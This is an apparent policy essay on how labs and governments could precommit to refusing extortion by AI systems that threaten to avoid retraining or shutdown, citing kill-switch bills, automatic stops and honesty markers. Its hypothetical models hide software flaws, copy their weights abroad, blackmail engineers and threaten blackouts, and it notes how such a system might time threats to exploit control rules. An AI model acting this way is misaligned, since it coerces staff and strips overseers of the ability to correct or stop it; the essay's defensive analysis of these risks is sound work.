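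Suppose a company plans to retrain a model that has behaved badly. The model says it has hidden a flaw in the company's software and copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a server abroad. It threatens to trigger the flaw and publish the weights unless the company drops the plan. To commit in advance to refusing such threats, the company would have to bind everyone who could let the model keep running unchanged, from the staff on duty to the board.

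OpenAI has fixed some decisions in advance, but they concern safety alerts rather than demands. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself goes down. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). In September, The Next Web (2026) reported that staff who respond to alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

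Under the 30-minute rule, anyone who wants the activity to continue has to vouch that nothing is wrong, so responders don't have to decide whether a pause is worth the lost work. A frightened responder could still lie or fail to press the button, but an automatic stop doesn't depend on a person the system could frighten. The Next Web reports that OpenAI ultimately wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

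A threatener can also target whoever decides whether to restart the model, so the laboratory needs a rule for restarts too, such as a delay of several days and approval from people who weren't on duty. While it is stopped, the model can't repeat its threat or raise its demands, but a timer it has already set will keep running, and so will a copy on someone else's server. A model could also publish a file within 35 seconds.

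The model also has to know about these rules and believe them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a self-described rough research note, suggests that a company reserve a pair of text markers for statements it promises are true. The company would filter the markers out of anything users type, let only a few administrators use them, and have a compliance officer review every use each quarter. It would also try to train its models on internal records of how staff have applied the policy, including any violations. Forethought designed this mainly for deals, but a company could use the same markers to tell its models that nobody can cancel a shutdown.

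Such records would embarrass a company that had once given in to a threat, because every later model would learn about it. Leaving the episode out would be riskier, since a model that discovered the omission would have reason to doubt the rest of the records. Even complete records might not persuade a model that has encountered many fictional people like Kyle. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* gives the same warning about promises.

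Competition would pressure a laboratory to give in, because refusing might mean withdrawing its best model while rivals went on selling theirs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival laboratories, but adds that the rivals may find it difficult to agree. A laboratory that refused a threat would have to pause without its rivals, at a time the model had chosen, perhaps the week before a product launch.

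Refusing might not deter these threats, because a model could have other reasons to carry them out. Having its weights on other people's computers helps a model whose goal is to survive, and a model opposed to the company's safety research may pursue the sabotage as an end in itself.

### A government threatened with mass harm

A system that controlled part of an electricity grid could threaten to black out a region unless a regulator withdrew a shutdown order. The legislature could forbid the regulator to give in, and any system trained on public documents would probably know about the law. But it might not believe that the government would obey the law, since a legislature can quickly suspend its own laws. Voters would see the deaths from a refusal immediately and know which minister to blame, whereas the harm from leaving a dangerous system running might come years later, under a different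 government.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still in committee in September, would provide part of a mechanism for making the commitment binding. It would let the homeland security secretary order a large AI company to shut down a model after a "covered incident". Interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction is one such incident, so blackmailing an engineer into cancelling a shutdown probably counts. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

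Once the secretary has ordered a shutdown, a threatener gains nothing by frightening officials into silence. It would have to make the secretary reverse a decision that the bill requires the secretary to report to Congress. Before the order, silence helps the threatener, because under the bill the secretary "may" order a shutdown but does not have to. A system that understood this would make its threat early and address it to the secretary.

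The bill also allows less drastic orders than a shutdown. The secretary can order a company to suspend a single account. That might have stopped MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, if its anonymous operator hadn't been switching between several companies' models.

One country's law doesn't bind another country's officials. If the AI system needs only one government to give it computers and electricity, it can make its demand to whichever seems most likely to yield. Hostage-takers had the same option when the United States refused their demands and its allies did not.

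### What existing rules cover

The AI Kill Switch Act contains no rule about demands made by an AI system. Hashim and colleagues describe no such rule in the SAFE AI Act or two rival bills, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, although all three would let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

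Plans for a loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system, are at an early stage. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little work on what to do once this has happened. He proposes a framework for both containing and neutralising the system and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) starts instead from China's existing system for managing emergencies, which has had a single national framework since the early 2000s.

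In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. Their summary of recommendations doesn't cover what an official may concede to a system that makes demands.

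OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Extortion of staff could fall under manipulation or loss of control, though OpenAI's announcement of the framework doesn't mention it. A laboratory may also have private instructions for employees who receive a threat, which could help them respond but can't deter a model that has no information about the instructions.

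In American federal prisons, captured staff have no authority. A laboratory could adapt this into a public rule that an employee under threat has no authority over the system that made the threat. The rule would work less well in a laboratory because everyone in a prison can see who has been captured, while an engineer's colleagues won't know about a blackmail message unless the engineer tells them.

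### What refusal would cost

Some systems will carry out their threats, and the people who suffer will often have had no say in the policy. If an engineer refuses to yield and their marriage ends as a result, the company gains a reputation for refusing that may protect it for years, but the engineer may never face another threat. Customers whose records a system publishes gain even less. An institution that asks people to bear such losses for its benefit should at least compensate them. People who don't expect compensation have more reason to give in secretly.

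A policy of refusal may also make staff ignore true warnings. Suppose a laboratory's systems send 200 true warnings a year and two threats disguised as warnings. After training on extortion, the staff recognize both threats and avoid two concessions, but they also dismiss ten true warnings. If an ignored warning does as much harm as a concession, the training is worthwhile only if it also deters at least eight further threats a year.

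Investigating a danger does not mean giving in to the demand, so the laboratory can avoid most of this drawback by having one team find out whether the danger is real and try to reduce it, while another team deals with the demand.

Any rule that nobody can override will sometimes be wrong. The engineers may have scheduled the wrong system for shutdown, or a lock may keep out the people trying to prevent a disaster, as the cockpit door did on the Germanwings flight. An institution could review its rule on fixed dates and forbid changes while a demand is outstanding, so that threats could not change the rule, but mistakes would then last until the next review. If the existing rule served a system's goals, the system could also make a threat just to postpone the review.

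Refusal can lead to escalation too. After one refusal, a system may do part of the damage to prove that it is serious, or look for something worse to threaten. Harsh penalties can encourage this. If a developer deletes every model that makes a threat, backing down won't save a model that has already made one. Italian kidnappers similarly had less reason to spare their victims when the penalty for kidnapping rose. The engineer's case avoids the problem, because the system loses less by dropping its threat than by carrying it out. But if developers treat models that back down more gently, a model risks less by making a threat.

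### An exception for catastrophe

Many people who would let an email leak rather than yield to extortion would not let thousands of people die. An exception for catastrophic threats is the obvious compromise, but it would give AI systems a reason to make those threats instead of smaller ones.

Suppose a regulator will have to restrict many AI systems over the next ten years, and that twenty of them would make a threat if they expected it to work. Each of the twenty could leak private data, which would do 50 units of harm, and ten could also cause a blackout, which would do 5,000. Giving in to either threat does 20 units of harm. Whatever the policy, two other systems will threaten a leak, and there is a 1% chance that one more will threaten a blackout. Every system knows the policy, carries out its threat if the regulator refuses, and does no harm if the regulator gives in.

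| Policy | Leaks threatened | Blackouts threatened | Average harm from conceding | Average harm from refusing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 2 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Judge each case | 22 | 0 | 440 | 0 | 440 |
| Refuse, except for blackouts | 2 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The counts leave out the unlikely extra blackout threat, which adds 50 to the average harm under full refusal and almost nothing under the other two policies.

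A regulator who judges each case separately always gives in, because giving in does less harm (20) than a leak (50), so systems don't need to threaten anything worse than a leak. If the regulator commits to refusing all threats except catastrophic ones, threatening a leak no longer works but threatening a blackout does, so the ten systems that can cause a blackout threaten one. Compared with judging each case, this policy halves the number of successful threats, but all of them are now threats of catastrophe.

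The total of 300 is optimistic. If the other ten systems can bluff, and the regulator can't tell that they're bluffing, they will threaten blackouts as well. The total then rises to 500, which is worse than judging each case. Preparing a blackout also risks causing one by accident. If that risk is 1% for each of the ten systems that can really cause a blackout, it adds 500 to the original 300, making 800.

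Leaving accidents aside, full refusal does less harm than the exception only if the chance of a blackout threat that refusal doesn't deter is below about 4%. Such a threat could come from a system that doesn't calculate, or from one that calculates but doesn't believe the government will refuse. Disbelief would be reasonable, since giving in does 20 units of harm and refusing does 5,000. A government that announces full refusal but would give in to a blackout threat has adopted the exception without saying so. If it keeps its word and refuses a system that expected it to yield, a single blackout does more than eleven times as much harm as judging every case would have done in ten years.

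Even if a blackout were a thousand times as harmful, the exception wouldn't automatically be the better policy. The losses from concessions would then hardly matter, and the better policy would be the one that led to fewer blackouts. If ten systems each had a 1% risk of an accident, the exception would lead to 0.1 blackouts on average. Full refusal would do better only if the chance of an undeterred threat were below roughly 10%, and nobody has good estimates of that chance or of the accident risk.

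A government could keep its exception secret, but the officials who might use it would have to know about it. The first use would probably reveal it to everyone else. A capable system could also guess that it existed from how governments have responded when their most valuable people were taken hostage.

Limiting what officials can concede may be safer than listing the threats that justify conceding. For example, a law might let them postpone a shutdown for six hours while hospitals switched to generators, but never let them cancel it or give the system new access. A system that stood to gain only six hours would have much less reason to threaten a blackout, unless it could use the time to escape. After the six hours, officials would have to refuse any further postponement, even though the system could still cause the blackout and they had already shown that the threat worried them.

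### Making refusal cheaper

Backups reduce the harm that an AI system can threaten. In the example, if hospitals and water companies could keep working through a blackout, so that it did 500 units of harm instead of 5,000, full refusal would do less harm than the exception as long as the chance of an undeterred blackout threat was below about 42%, rather than 4%. Backups also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so the money isn't wasted if no AI system ever makes a threat.

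Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary is to consider requiring companies to be able to move operations from a dangerous model to a backup or an earlier version. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's exercises on a robot insurgency gave priority to stronger infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. A government writing such a plan could decide, while conditions were calm, which services it would protect first and who would have to refuse extortion demands.

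A laboratory can reduce what its engineers have to lose by credibly promising not to dismiss anyone over a secret that a system exposes. The engineer in the first example would lose 10 units if the files came out. If 6 of those come from losing the job, the promise means that an engineer who refuses would lose at most 4. An engineer who is free to choose would then yield only if the threat had more than a 50% chance of being real, up from 20% without the promise. The laboratory could limit the promise to people who report a threat within an hour, which would give them a reason to report it before they had time to bargain.

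This protection has limits. An employer can't repair a marriage or excuse a serious crime, and an engineer who had been stealing from the company might welcome a threat if reporting it brought an amnesty. Reports should go to someone other than the engineer's manager, because the same system may be threatening the manager too. Somani and colleagues want governments to provide disclosure channels and safeguards for whistleblowers at AI companies, and Forethought's draft bars a company from retaliating against staff who report breaches of its honesty policy. Both would help an engineer who feared that the company would rather hide the threat, though neither was written for victims of extortion.

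Early disclosure removes some threats altogether. An engineer who has already told a spouse about an affair has less to fear from a system that threatens to reveal it. Similarly, a company that regularly publishes its failures gives its models fewer secrets to use against it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and began a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

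The law could make secret concessions harder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require some developers to report AI incidents to the commerce secretary, while the AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident to the homeland security secretary. Those reports could expose a concession, but they would come too late to help an engineer who has seven minutes to answer a threat. The Kill Switch Act also exempts the non-public information in these reports from freedom of information laws. That protects victims' privacy, but it leaves other AI systems with no public record of refusals to learn from. Regulators could instead publish yearly totals of the threats companies reported and the threats they gave in to, without naming anyone.
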